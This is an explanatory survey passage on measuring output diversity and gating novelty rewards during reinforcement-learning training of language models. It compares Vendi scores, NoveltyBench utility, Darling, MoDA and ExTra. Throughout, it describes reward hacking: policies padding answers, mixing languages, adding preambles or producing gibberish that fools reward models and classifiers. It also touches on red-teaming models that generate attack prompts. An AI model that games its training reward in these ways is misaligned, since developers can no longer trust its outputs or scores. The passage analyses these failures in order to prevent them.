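The Vendi score is 1 for ten identical responses and 10 for ten with no similarity to each other. Average distance becomes less sensitive as variety increases. Going from 10 equally common, unrelated answers to 20 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95, but doubles the Vendi score. Random text also gets a high Vendi score. With the distances above, ten strings of noise score 9.9, compared with 3.7 for ten good responses. Friedman and Dieng recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality.

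Diversity scores can also stay stable while a model gets worse. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) studied self-training, in which a model learns from generated text over several generations. By generation nine, distinct-2, distinct-3, a repetition score and self-BLEU had all changed by less than 0.025 at the normal temperature, while cross-perplexity was 3.8 times worse. In every run, an entropy measure that counts rare and common items equally fell, while another that depends mostly on common items rose on the same texts.

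### Counting only acceptable outputs

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a measure called effective semantic diversity, which is the number of different meanings among the valid responses divided by the number of all responses. Nonsense lowers the score because it counts only in the denominator.

They tested it mainly on programs, whose validity and meaning a computer can check. Each of 108 tasks described an input, gave an example and asked for a function, without saying what the function should compute. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two programs had the same meaning if they gave the same outputs on all the test inputs. The researchers sampled 32 programs per task from Llama models and versions of them with different post-training, using three prompt formats.

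The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation, where 0.8 counts as large. A positive value means the preference-tuned models scored higher. That group includes models trained by reinforcement learning and by direct preference optimisation. "Supervised" refers to models trained only on example responses.

| Comparison with preference-tuned models | Difference in meaning | Embedding distance |
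|---|---|---|
| Base models, all programs | +1.29 | −2.29 |
| Supervised models, all programs | +0.77 | −1.86 |
| Supervised models, valid programs only | −1.31 | −1.39 |

The base models are more diverse by embedding distance but less diverse by effective semantic diversity. The same reversal appeared in creative writing when GPT-4.1-mini judged both quality and similarity. The base models scored far higher on diversity alone (d = −4.58) but lower when the score also included quality (d = +1.53).

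The last row compares only valid programs, and in it the preference-tuned models produced more repetition than the supervised ones. They scored higher overall because many more of their programs were valid, so the results don't show that preference tuning makes a model produce more ideas. Some of the base models' failures may also reflect formatting, although two of the three prompts included examples.

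The validity test is lenient enough for noise to pass. A function that ignores its input and returns an arbitrary number is valid, and each new number counts as a new meaning. A program that calls a random number generator could count as different from an exact copy of itself, unless the tests fix the random seed. This measure would therefore have the noisy-TV problem if it were used as a training reward.

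Shypula and colleagues also define a pairwise version, because the simple count depends on the number of responses. Their main formula treats a valid and an invalid response as different, so nonsense can raise the score. The formula in their appendix gives such a pair zero, which fits the purpose better. The discrepancy probably doesn't affect their results, because most of the program comparisons use the simple count, the valid-only comparison has no mixed pairs, and the writing tests use the appendix formula.

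NoveltyBench takes a different approach, which Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, base on a user who keeps asking for another answer. After each response, the user continues with probability p, which they set to 0.8. A response earns its quality score uᵢ if it differs from all earlier ones, and nothing if it repeats one:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) · Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · newᵢ · uᵢ

Here k is the number of responses, usually ten, and newᵢ is 1 or 0. The first response counts most. A classifier trained on 1,000 labelled pairs determines whether two responses are equivalent, meaning that a user who had seen one would gain little from the other. On 100 test pairs, its labels matched human judgments 79% of the time according to the main text, or 71% according to the appendix. A reward model provides the quality score, which the researchers convert to a scale from 1 to 10.

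Among the 20 models tested, Llama-3.2-1B gave the most distinct answers, 6.74 out of ten, but ranked only 15th on utility, with 2.81. Gemma-2-2b ranked second on distinct answers, with 5.66, and first on utility, with 4.63. Counting distinct answers alone would have hidden this difference in quality.

The quality scale starts at 1, so even nonsense adds to the utility score if the classifier labels it as new. A model that repeats one perfect answer ten times has a utility of 2.24. Replacing the nine repeats with nine different pieces of nonsense would raise its utility to 3.02. A scale that started at zero would remove this gain.

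Nguyen and Dieng (2024), in *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design*, multiply the Vendi score of a set by the average quality of its items. They tested the method on finding drugs and materials and on reinforcement learning, and report 70% to 170% more effective discoveries than rival methods. These results don't show that the score can detect incoherent text.

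In fact, it can reward nonsense of zero quality. Suppose n responses have a Vendi score of v, and a model adds one that is worthless and unlike all the others. The average quality falls by a factor of n/(n + 1), but the Vendi score rises, and working through its formula shows that their product changes by a factor of

(n/v)^(1/(n + 1))

Since v is at most n, this factor is at least 1, and adding the nonsense raises the total whenever the existing responses overlap at all. Nguyen and Dieng also use a stricter measure that includes only items that pass a test in the Vendi score, so nonsense adds nothing to it.

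*Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) points out that the weighted score also works only if average quality is not negative. Many reward models give negative scores, and if the average is negative, more variety would lower the weighted score.

### Ten responses, four of them nonsense

Suppose a prompt asks for something to do on a rainy afternoon. Before training, a model gives ten readable responses containing four ideas, which occur four, three, two and one times. After training with a novelty bonus, it gives six readable responses containing only three ideas, which occur three, two and one times. The other four responses are noise, each a different string of nonsense.

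For simplicity, assume that two responses have a similarity of 1 if they share the same idea and 0 otherwise. Readable responses have a quality of 8 out of 10 and nonsense has a quality of 1, which become 0.8 and 0.1 for the weighted Vendi score. The utility is an average over every possible order of the responses.

| Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 0.78 | 0.91 |
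| Vendi score | 3.60 | 6.26 |
| Number of distinct answers | 4 | 7 |
| Quality-weighted Vendi score | 2.88 | 3.26 |
| Vendi score, readable responses only | 3.60 | 2.75 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| NoveltyBench utility | 4.62 | 3.60 |

The scores without a quality condition all rise. The quality-weighted Vendi score also rises, and would still rise to 3.01 if the nonsense had a quality of zero. The last three scores fall, as they should. The pairwise formula in Shypula and colleagues' main text gives 0.78 both times, but the result of the formula in their appendix falls from 0.78 to 0.24.

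These results assume that the quality test rejects nonsense. If it passed all ten responses, effective semantic diversity would rise from 0.40 to 0.70. Fluent filler after a correct answer could also pass the test.

### Signs to watch during training

Most of these scores require several responses to each prompt, so developers may calculate them only occasionally. Cheaper measurements can warn them earlier.

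A sudden rise in entropy suggests that the policy is giving probability to meaningless tokens, as happened in Jiang and colleagues' run. However, low entropy doesn't guarantee clean text, since entropy fell in the model that put stray non-English characters into its stories. A policy that adds the same kind of filler to every answer can also have low entropy.

If a model's responses grow longer, it may be padding them, especially if many reach the token limit. It may also have learned to reason at greater length, so developers need to compare length with accuracy. For tasks with a marked final answer, they can measure trailing filler more directly by counting the tokens after the answer. Neither count would detect a stray word in the middle of a sentence.

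Language-identification software can flag a response that switches from English to Chinese. It is less likely to detect a single foreign token in a long response, and it can't flag English nonsense such as the "Schedulers" that appeared beside correct solutions. Translation requests and foreign names would also cause false alarms.

Perplexity under the reference model rises when text becomes unusual, and *Intent Factored Generation* uses it as a rough measure of incoherence. However, a single surprising token hardly changes the average. Checking the highest surprisal in each response would catch that token, but would also flag many legitimate names and numbers. Perplexity can also rise because of a good new idea or fall because the text is repetitive.

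People can notice all of these failures, including a fluent change of subject, if they read each response to the end. But they can read only a small fraction of the output. If 1% of responses are nonsense, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance. Reading the responses with the highest novelty bonuses should uncover degenerate solutions sooner, but only a random sample can show how common they are.

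## Paying for novelty only when quality passes a test

In the rainy-afternoon example, the scores that counted only readable responses fell when nonsense replaced good answers. Developers can build the same condition into the reward, so that a response gets little or no novelty bonus unless it is also good. They can multiply the novelty score by the quality score, give the bonus only above a quality threshold, or give it only for correct answers. A threshold or correctness test used this way is called a quality gate.

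### Four responses under four rewards

Suppose the prompt is a mathematics problem that the policy nearly always solves the same way. This time it produces the usual solution, a correct solution by a different method, a fluent but wrong solution and a string of nonsense. A reward model scores their quality and an encoder scores their novelty, both from 0 to 1. The table uses invented scores, a novelty weight λ of 2 and a quality threshold of 0.6. In the last column, an outcome reward of 1 or 0 replaces the quality score.

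| Response | Quality | Novelty | Added | Multiplied | Threshold gate | Correctness gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual solution | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Different method | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Wrong solution | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense | 0.1 | 0.95 | 2.0 | 0.095 | 0.1 | 0 |

Adding the scores gives nonsense the highest reward. The other three rewards rank the different method first, as a developer would want, but multiplication ranks the rest badly. It puts nonsense above the usual solution, because nonsense has 9.5 times the novelty and an eighth of the quality. The usual solution also earns less than the group's mean reward of 0.17, while the wrong solution earns slightly more, so training makes the usual solution less likely and the wrong one slightly more likely.

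Like the quality-weighted Vendi score, multiplication also fails when quality is negative, because more novelty then lowers the reward.

Both gates rank the nonsense last or tied for last. But a hard threshold makes the total jump at the cutoff. If the reward model had given the different method 0.59 instead of 0.8, its total would have dropped from 1.6 to 0.59, below that of the usual solution.

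### Multiplying quality by novelty

Darling, a method from Li and colleagues, multiplies a response's quality score by its novelty score, which is the share of the other responses in its group that differ from it in meaning. In a group of four where two responses make the same joke and the other two each make a different one, the duplicates score 2/3 for novelty and the others score 1.

This way of scoring novelty limits the weakness in the table. If a group of eight contains seven copies of a good answer and one piece of nonsense, each copy differs from the nonsense and scores 1/7. The nonsense scores 1, so it gets a higher reward only if its quality is more than a seventh of the good answer's. This assumes the classifier makes no mistakes, but the real one, trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier, agreed with people on 78% of held-out pairs. For mathematics, Li and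 colleagues trained a second classifier on labels from Llama-3.3-70B. It reached 89% on 200 examples, but this measures agreement with another model rather than with people.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with several versions of the reward. The first two columns give the percentage of comparisons the model won, as judged by GPT-4o. The last column gives the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench.

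| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard v2.0, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| Quality + difference in meaning | 53.2 | 69.2 | 5.23 |
| Quality × difference in meaning (Darling) | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |
| Quality × new four-word sequences | 53.8 | 71.9 | 3.59 |

Adding the two scores worked nearly as well as multiplying them. Li and colleagues rescaled the scores to the same mean and spread before adding them, while multiplication needs no rescaling and no weight to tune. The comparison therefore supports multiplication as the simpler option, but it provides little evidence about whether multiplication is better at preventing nonsense, since neither version seems to have produced much.

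Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation made a larger difference. Darling gave 5.49 distinct answers without the division and 3.35 with it. Li and colleagues explain that a reward model's score is the response's true quality plus error. When the responses in a group are about equally good, most of the variation between their scores is error, and the division magnifies it.

The version that rewarded new four-word sequences scored well with the judge but gave fewer distinct answers. On competition mathematics, the policy often earned the novelty bonus by writing in another language or reflecting on how hard the problem was. The bonus was multiplied by a quality score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so this text could increase the reward only in responses that also reached the right answer, much like the filler after correct solutions described earlier. Average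 accuracy on a single attempt at four competitions was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for plain GRPO and 26.9% for Darling. With 128 attempts, the model solved 54.5% of the problems, compared with 53.4% for plain GRPO and 61.0% for Darling.

In this experiment, the choice of novelty score mattered more than how Li and colleagues combined it with quality. Writing in another language changes every word sequence, but a classifier trained to recognise different solution methods is less likely to count the change as new.

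### A threshold for each prompt

*Forty Shades of Blue* introduces MoDA, a method that uses a hard threshold. MoDA trains one model to answer under six labels, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6", and compares the six responses with each other. After training, a developer can use the labels to get varied answers or leave them out to get an ordinary one.

Reward-model scores aren't comparable across prompts, because a score that is excellent for one may be poor for another. MoDA therefore sets a separate threshold for each prompt. Before training, the initial model answers the prompt five times and a reward model scores the answers. If the lowest, average and highest scores are s_min, s_mean and s_max, the threshold is

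τ = s_min + α(s_max − s_mean)

If the initial model's responses score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and α is set to 0.5 for illustration, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5. A new response can therefore score below the initial model's average of 5 and still qualify for the bonus. One bad sample can also lower the threshold a lot. With scores of 2, 8, 8, 8 and 8, the threshold is only 2.6.

The full reward for response i, with quality score s_i, is

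R_i = μ · tanh((s_i − τ)/σ) + 100 · g_i · d_i + penalties

The first term rewards quality. It is zero at the threshold and cannot exceed μ. How quickly it rises is determined by σ, which depends on the spread of the initial model's scores. The gate g_i is 1 if s_i is at least τ and 0 otherwise. The novelty score d_i is half the cosine distance between the response's embedding and the nearest sibling's, so two identical responses both score zero. The penalties are the ones mentioned earlier for length, language and formatting, and the formatting penalty also covers mentioning the role label.

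With a novelty weight of 100, the gate provides nearly all the protection for quality. Among responses that pass, the quality term varies only between 0 and μ. If μ is 1, an increase of 0.01 in d_i adds as much reward as moving from the bottom of that range to the top, so a mediocre response that just passes can easily receive a higher reward than an excellent one that is slightly less unusual.

### Training without the gate

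The paper's ablations, which retrain the model with parts of the method changed or removed, give the most direct evidence that a gate matters. The table shows average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, first without role labels and then with them. Embedding diversity is the average cosine distance between responses to held-out open-ended prompts.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy without labels | Accuracy with labels | Embedding diversity |
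|---|---|---|---|
| None, labels added to the prompt | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Added, novelty weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Added, novelty weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Added, novelty weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| MoDA | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

Training for diversity alone gave the highest diversity, but accuracy with the labels collapsed to 10.7%. Adding quality to the reward did not prevent the collapse when the novelty weight was 10 or 100. MoDA also uses a weight of 100, yet its accuracy with the labels was 71.6%. The gate is the obvious explanation, but the paper describes the additive reward only as a weighted sum of quality and diversity, so that reward may have lacked the penalties as well as the gate.

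Without role labels (first column), the diversity-only model scored less than two points below the untrained one, so a developer who tested it only on ordinary prompts would have found almost nothing wrong. Every response during training came with a role label, and the model seems to have linked its degenerate behaviour to those labels.

A novelty weight of 1 did no harm, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that adding the two scores works about as well as multiplying them when their scales are similar. The case for a gate is therefore strongest when a developer wants a large novelty weight or can't easily find a safe one. The six labels contributed less than you would expect from the method's description. A version trained with only one label reached 69.9% accuracy and a diversity of 0.239, close to MoDA's results.

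In the paper's main results, MoDA's diversity is higher, at 0.482, probably because that version trained for four passes over the data instead of two. Its accuracy is also 10.3 points higher than the untrained model's, but more than four fifths of that gain comes from two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. The untrained model scored 22.2% on TruthfulQA, against 64.9% when it could reason before answering, so part of the gain may come from answering in the expected format.

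The gate worked less well when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on. Diversity on the open-ended prompts rose from 0.136 to 0.909, close to the diversity-only model's 0.993. Ten answers to the same question usually have much in common, so diversity this high suggests that some answers had gone off topic or stopped making sense. NoveltyBench utility fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Accuracy on the general benchmarks rose by a point, but the researchers measured it without the labels.

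### A competitor's test of Darling

The MoDA paper also trained Qwen3-8B with Darling and tested it on PreScience, a task in which a model reads earlier research papers and proposes a title and abstract for a follow-up. Embedding diversity rose from 0.155 for the untrained model to 0.541 with Darling, but quality fell from 4.25 to 2.33 out of 10, so multiplying by quality evidently didn't prevent the loss.

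This is weak evidence against Darling, because a competitor ran the test and trained that version on MoDA's mixture of prompts. A second version, trained on the kind of prompts that Li and colleagues used, scored 0.192 for diversity and 4.03 for quality, similar to MoDA's 0.176 and 3.96. The test also used only ten sets of earlier papers. Its quality score measures how closely a proposal resembles the real follow-up paper, so an original and sensible proposal can score badly. A model that proposes ten different papers will usually be further from the real one than a model that repeats its best guess.

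### Rewarding only correct answers

For problems with a known answer, the gate can be the answer check itself. In ExTra, the method of Hu and colleagues, the novelty score is

b(y) = 1 − (highest cosine similarity to a stored or sibling correct response), if y is correct

b(y) = 0, if y is wrong

The memory keeps the six most recent correct responses to each prompt. Wrong answers get no novelty bonus, however strange they are, so novelty can never raise their reward above a correct answer's.

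Hu and colleagues add this bonus after GRPO has normalised the task rewards. Suppose a group contains two correct responses, with novelty scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and two wrong ones. Without a bonus, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If a bonus with a weight of 1 is added before normalisation, the rewards are 1.9, 1.1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1.43, +0.44, −0.94 and −0.94. The less novel correct response gets less than half the reinforcement it would get without the bonus. At a weight of 5, the rewards are 5.5, 1.5, 0 and 0. The less novel correct response is then below the mean of 1.75, so its advantage is negative and training makes a correct solution less likely.

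Adding the bonus afterwards with a weight of 1 gives +1.9, +1.1, −1 and −1. Both correct responses keep a positive advantage at any weight. If the whole group is correct, the task reward contributes nothing, so the update depends entirely on novelty, but the bonus still scales with its weight. The bonus has no baseline of its own, which makes the update noisier.

Even when only correct answers can earn a novelty reward, some weights on that reward can still hurt performance. The table gives average results on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. All four runs also used ExTra's method, described below, for problems that the policy never solves.

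| Novelty weight | Correct on one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

At a weight of 5, the model did worse on both measures than with no novelty bonus, and worse than plain GRPO, which scored 47.1% and 66.4%. Hu and colleagues conclude that novelty should complement the correctness reward without dominating it. Their results don't show why performance fell. The policy may have padded correct solutions to make them look different, or the larger advantages may have made its updates too large.

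The policy can pad its solutions because the gate checks only the answer. Hu and colleagues prove that their bonus equals the number of new kinds of correct solution, but they assume that similarity is 1 between solutions of the same kind and 0 between solutions of different kinds. In the earlier calculation, adding an unrelated passage lowered a solution's similarity to its siblings to 0.67, which would earn the policy a bonus of 0.33 for a method it had already used.

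The choice of novelty score mattered here too. Replacing embedding distance with a count of new four-word sequences lowered the share of problems solved in a single attempt by only one point, but the share solved within 16 attempts fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. Using the policy's own surprisal gave 49.4% for a single attempt and 67.9% within 16. Embedding distance added about 200 seconds to each training step, compared with 37 for word sequences.

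If every response in a group is wrong, the gate gives no novelty bonus, so the bonus can't help with the problems where the policy most needs to explore. ExTra handles these problems separately, by taking the partial solution that the policy generated with the lowest average entropy and having the policy continue from there in a later batch. Without the novelty bonus, this method raised single-attempt accuracy by 0.9 points over plain GRPO but lowered the share of problems solved within 16 attempts by 1.2 points. Combining it with the bonus raised the two measures by 4.9 and 6.8 points. Gains on a second small model, Nemotron-1.5B, were smaller, at 1.0 and 2.6 points.

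### When the judge is wrong

A gate that rejects nearly all nonsense can still fail, because training favours whatever gets through. Suppose the reward model in the opening example mistakenly gives one kind of nonsense a quality of 0.6. This nonsense passes the threshold and gets a reward of 0.6 + 2 × 0.95 = 2.5, while the different method gets 1.6. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds of the nonsense over the different method by e¹⁸, or about 66 million. The nonsense would then be more common than the different method even if the reference model produced it only a ten-millionth as often. A developer who tested the gate on ordinary nonsense might never find the kind that passes.

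*Forty Shades of Blue* reports milder failures of this sort. After training, GLM-4-9B, another small model, began answers with useless preambles such as "As a model...". The reward model behind the gate tends to favour long answers and did not give answers with preambles lower scores, and the length penalty was too weak to prevent them. The model's NoveltyBench score was about 2.7, down from 4.14 before training. Deleting the preambles raised it to 3.3, so they explain only part of the drop.

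Responses that mixed languages also passed the quality test. The paper reports that, in some cases, quality fell without the language penalty because the policy earned reward by mixing languages. The penalty usually had a weight of 0.1, compared with 100 for novelty, so a response that loses 0.1 for being in the wrong language can make up the loss with a 0.001 increase in its novelty score. GLM-4-9B often answered in the wrong language, so the researchers raised the penalty weight for that model to 10 or 100 (the paper gives both figures).

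Reward models can also make worse errors. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that leading reward models, including one from the family that MoDA uses, can score some gibberish above good reference answers. Random tokens, however, scored low.

The judge of novelty can also be wrong. The shopping question that got "Amazon" four times asked for a single store and no explanation. After training with Darling, the same model recommended Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each time with several lines of unwanted reasons. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, but the repeat doesn't help someone looking for a second store.

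A judge can also reject good responses. Reward models learn from human preferences between typical answers, so an unusual answer may get a low score because it is unfamiliar. A high threshold then withholds the bonus from responses it should encourage, while a low one admits more nonsense. MoDA's threshold depends on the scores of the initial model's answers, which adjusts for prompts where the reward model gives low scores to all answers, but not for a reward model that gives low scores only to original ones.

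## Coherence filters, relevance checks and perplexity bounds

A quality gate relies on a single judgement of the whole response, but developers can also test for particular faults. A coherence filter rejects or penalises text that is not well-formed language, and a relevance check tests whether a response is about the prompt. A perplexity bound rejects text to which the reference model assigns too low a probability or, less often, too high a one. These tests don't require a correct answer for comparison, so they also work for open-ended writing.

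### An early case from dialogue

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, wanted to stop chatbots from giving dull replies. Their ordinary model was trained on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. For the question "What is your name?", it assigned "I don't know" an average log-probability of −0.91 and "My name is Robert" a lower −1.55. "I don't know" and three other stock replies made up 32% of its output.

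The ordinary model chose the reply y with the highest log p(y | x), where x is the user's message. Li and colleagues subtracted the reply's general likelihood, which a language model estimates without seeing the message:

score(y) = log p(y | x) − λ log p(y)

The second term is a surprisal bonus. The reply "I don't know" fits almost any message, so its overall likelihood is high and its bonus is small. The researchers used the formula only to choose replies, not to train the model.

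The same bonus favours bad grammar, because fluent sentences also have a high general likelihood. In theory the first term prevents this when λ is below 1. If a mistake lowers both log-probabilities by 10, then at λ = 0.9 the score changes by −10 + 9, a loss of 1. But if the first log-probability falls by only 8 while the second still falls by 10, the mistake raises the score by 1. In practice, the system tended to choose ungrammatical replies that the first term had not penalised enough.

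The researchers' repair was to apply the subtraction only to the first γ words:

score(y) = log p(y | x) − λ · Σ log p(y_k | y₁ … y_(k−1)), summed over k ≤ γ

The first words of a reply largely determine the rest, so a push away from "I don't know" has the most effect there. The ungrammatical passages tended to come later, especially in long replies, where the user's message has less influence on the next word. After word γ, the mistake in the example lowers the score by the full 8 instead of raising it by 1. A mistake among the first γ words can still raise the score.

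On film dialogue, this method raised BLEU (here, overlap with the real reply) from 1.28 to 1.74 and distinct-2 from 0.014 to 0.066. The paper gives no count of ungrammatical replies with and without the repair, so the evidence that the repair works is mainly the researchers' own observation. One of their randomly chosen examples still reads "I know him as much."

They also tried a method that needs no such repair. The ordinary model proposes a list of replies, and the system ranks them by

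(1 − λ) log p(y | x) + λ log p(x | y)

The new term is high when the message would be easy to guess from the reply. The chosen reply is usually grammatical because the candidates are. On Twitter conversations this method scored higher than the first, with a BLEU of 5.22 against 4.86 and a distinct-2 of 0.270 against 0.175. It did worse on film dialogue, which Li and colleagues attribute to the candidate list, since no ranking can yield an interesting reply if all the candidates are dull.

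### Guessing the prompt from the response

Franceschelli and Musolesi's context-based score, described earlier, uses the same relevance term but reverses the sign of log p(y | x). The 2015 ranking gives log p(y | x) a positive weight when λ is below 1, so likely replies score higher. In the newer score, unlikely replies score higher, so only the relevance term keeps out noise.

To estimate that term, they append a question such as "How would you describe this text?" to the response and measure the probability that a frozen model assigns to the prompt as the answer.

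Suppose the prompt again asks for one tip for falling asleep. The table uses invented surprisals, averaged per token. The score adds λ_o times the response's surprisal and subtracts λ_v times the prompt's, with λ_o = 1.

| Response | Prompt's surprisal | Response's surprisal | Score, λ_v = 1 | Score, λ_v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try to relax." | 1.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 | −9.8 |
| "Keep the bedroom cool and dark." | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −7.0 |
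| "An octopus has three hearts." | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 | −17.6 |
| "plinth 47 oso vel gradient teacup" | 4.0 | 15.0 | 11.0 | −9.0 |
| "One tip for falling asleep: plinth 47 oso" | 0.8 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 3.2 |

With equal weights, the score ranks the bedroom tip above the dull one, as intended, but still ranks random tokens first. The bedroom tip outscores random tokens only when λ_v is above 5.2. At that value, the last response scores far higher than either because it repeats the question before adding noise. Repeating the question also defeated Chen and colleagues' check, which was based on embedding similarity to the prompt.

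In an earlier version of their paper, Franceschelli and Musolesi trained Llama3-8B to write poems in a requested style and tone. They counted a poem as clean if it contained no noisy text, and they checked for passages copied from about 84,000 public-domain poems.

| Reward | Clean poems, training prompts | Clean poems, new prompts | Longest copied passage, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 100% | 100% | 8 tokens |
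| Score as defined | 100% | 100% | 41 tokens |
| Each term rescaled by running statistics | 80% | 60% | 7 tokens |
| Each term rescaled within the batch | 76% | 40% | 6 tokens |

Without rescaling, the relevance term had more influence. The poems stayed free of noise, but their originality did not rise substantially, and at least one reproduced a long passage from an existing poem. Rescaling shifted the emphasis to originality. Copying almost disappeared, but 60% of the poems for new prompts contained noise when the rescaling was done within the batch. This fits the example, in which surprisal differs far more between random tokens and the good tip than relevance does.

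Training with the score barely changed performance on mathematics. A model that solved 78.0% of GSM8K problems before training solved between 77.6% and 79.0% afterwards, depending on the version of the reward. Its accuracy on the harder MATH problems went from 33.6% to between 32.9% and 34.0%. The later version of the paper compares each token's probability with that of the most likely token at the same position. The researchers find this balances the two terms better, particularly when too much weight on originality would pull a good model away from its normal text.

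### Gibberish classifiers

A coherence filter can be a separate classifier that estimates the probability that a text is gibberish. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, used one while training a small model to write test prompts that expose unwanted behaviour in another model. For a generated text y, they maximise the average of

R + G(y) − β · KL − λ_E · log π(y) + Σ λ_i · b_i(y)

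R scores the other model's response to y, and G(y) is minus the probability that y is gibberish. The fourth term is an entropy bonus. The last term adds two novelty bonuses, one based on overlap of word sequences and the other on embedding similarity, both measured against everything the policy has written so far.

The classifier is a publicly available model. Its documentation gives examples of three kinds of gibberish: random characters, unconnected words and sentences with grammatical errors.

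Hong and colleagues set β to only 0.001, which explains why they might need such a penalty. By the earlier estimate, 20 random tokens would then reduce the reward by only 0.08. The classifier can subtract up to 1, but the two novelty bonuses could together add more than that, because each has a weight of 1 and, according to the paper, a range of about 1. Gibberish would also have to provoke the right response from the other model to earn R, which probably gives some further protection.

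The researchers reported that the penalty was easy to satisfy and that most of the generated text was not gibberish. They did not run the same training without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown. In a simpler task without a classifier, they varied the KL weight, but none of the values they tried produced test prompts that were both effective and varied.

*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) includes the missing comparison, though with a different training algorithm. Without a fluency guard, the policy settled on gibberish that the reward model scored highly, and it found no successful test prompts. Tying the reward to the reference model's likelihood produced some successes but little variety. The likelihood also depended on length and penalised rare tokens such as proper nouns. Since the policy used gibberish to exploit the reward model, the experiment supports using a coherence guard in general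 but doesn't isolate the effect of a novelty bonus.

Developers also have to decide whether to use the classifier's score as a penalty or a constraint. A penalty still rewards the policy for lowering the gibberish probability from 10% to 2%, even if both texts read well. A constraint only requires the probability to stay below a limit. *DiveR-CT* (2024) compared the two and found the constraint slightly better, which it attributes to the policy having more freedom.

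Either way, the policy can learn to produce whatever the classifier misses. *GenBreak* (2025) used the same classifier alongside a diversity reward, and after long training the policy began to overuse punctuation, which the classifier did not flag as gibberish. *GenBreak* added a reward term with simple punctuation rules to correct this. Fluent filler is harder to prevent because a gibberish classifier is right to accept it.

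### Upper limits, bands and the KL penalty

Developers can use perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token, to test coherence without a separate classifier. An upper limit rejects text above a chosen perplexity. A two-sided band also rejects text that is too predictable.

In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) used an upper limit on perplexity to protect a different kind of reward, one based on the model's agreement with itself. Their model writes tasks that it judges feasible or infeasible for itself, then assesses each task eight more times. The reward is the share of those eight assessments that agree with the majority. During training, the researchers saw the model writing tasks that were too simple or needlessly complex, with keywords that made agreement more likely. So they began to discard tasks that closely resembled existing ones, contained certain keywords such as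 "video", or had a perplexity above a fixed threshold under the base model.

Kale and Dhami say the perplexity filter ensures fluent, well-formed tasks, which is the most such a filter could do. An upper limit on perplexity won't exclude overly simple tasks, which usually have low perplexity, or complex ones in ordinary English. One of the paper's examples from late in training asks for a program that solves a sliding puzzle, then adds a long series of fluent demands. The paper doesn't give the threshold or test the system without the filter.

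Discarding a text leaves it out of the policy update, so training neither reinforces nor discourages it, whereas a low reward makes the policy less likely to write it again.

The next table applies a band of 1 to 4 nats per token (a perplexity of about 2.7 to 55) to six 100-token responses. The surprisals are illustrative and use the earlier figure of 15 nats for a random token.

| Response | Average surprisal | Perplexity | Upper limit only | Band |
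|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 15 | 3.3 million | rejected | rejected |
| One phrase repeated throughout | 0.2 | 1.2 | accepted | rejected |
| Ordinary answer with one random token | 2.1 | 8 | accepted | accepted |
| Correct answer followed by fluent filler | 2.0 | 7 | accepted | accepted |
| 25 random tokens among 75 repeated ones | 3.9 | 49 | accepted | accepted |
| Original and sensible answer | 4.5 | 90 | rejected | rejected |

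Repetition lowers perplexity because a language model soon predicts another copy of a phrase after seeing it several times. A lower limit rejects pure repetition, but the fifth response passes because it mixes repetition with noise. Checking short stretches of text separately would make it harder for such mixtures to pass. The lower limit can also wrongly reject routine text, which can be very predictable. The mathematics solution in the earlier example of filler averaged 1 nat, exactly at the edge of this band.

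No single perplexity band suits every prompt, because a poem normally has a higher perplexity than an answer to an arithmetic problem. A developer could set the band for each prompt from a sample of the reference model's responses, much as MoDA does for quality. The band would still reject an original answer that was less likely than every response in the sample.

The KL penalty works as a soft upper limit. It lowers the reward for unlikely text rather than rejecting it, so a large enough novelty bonus can outweigh the penalty. At β = 0.001, the penalty for writing 100 random tokens is only 0.42, whereas a hard limit rejects the text at any bonus weight. However, a hard limit gives the policy no incentive to stay well inside it. If the bonus is surprisal itself, the policy gets the most reward by writing text that only just passes.

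The penalty doesn't work as a soft lower limit. Suppose a policy always gives the same 100-token response. If that response is ordinary text with an average surprisal of 2 nats per token, the penalty at β = 0.05 is 0.05 × 200 = 10. If it repeats one phrase, at 0.2 nats per token, the penalty is only 1.

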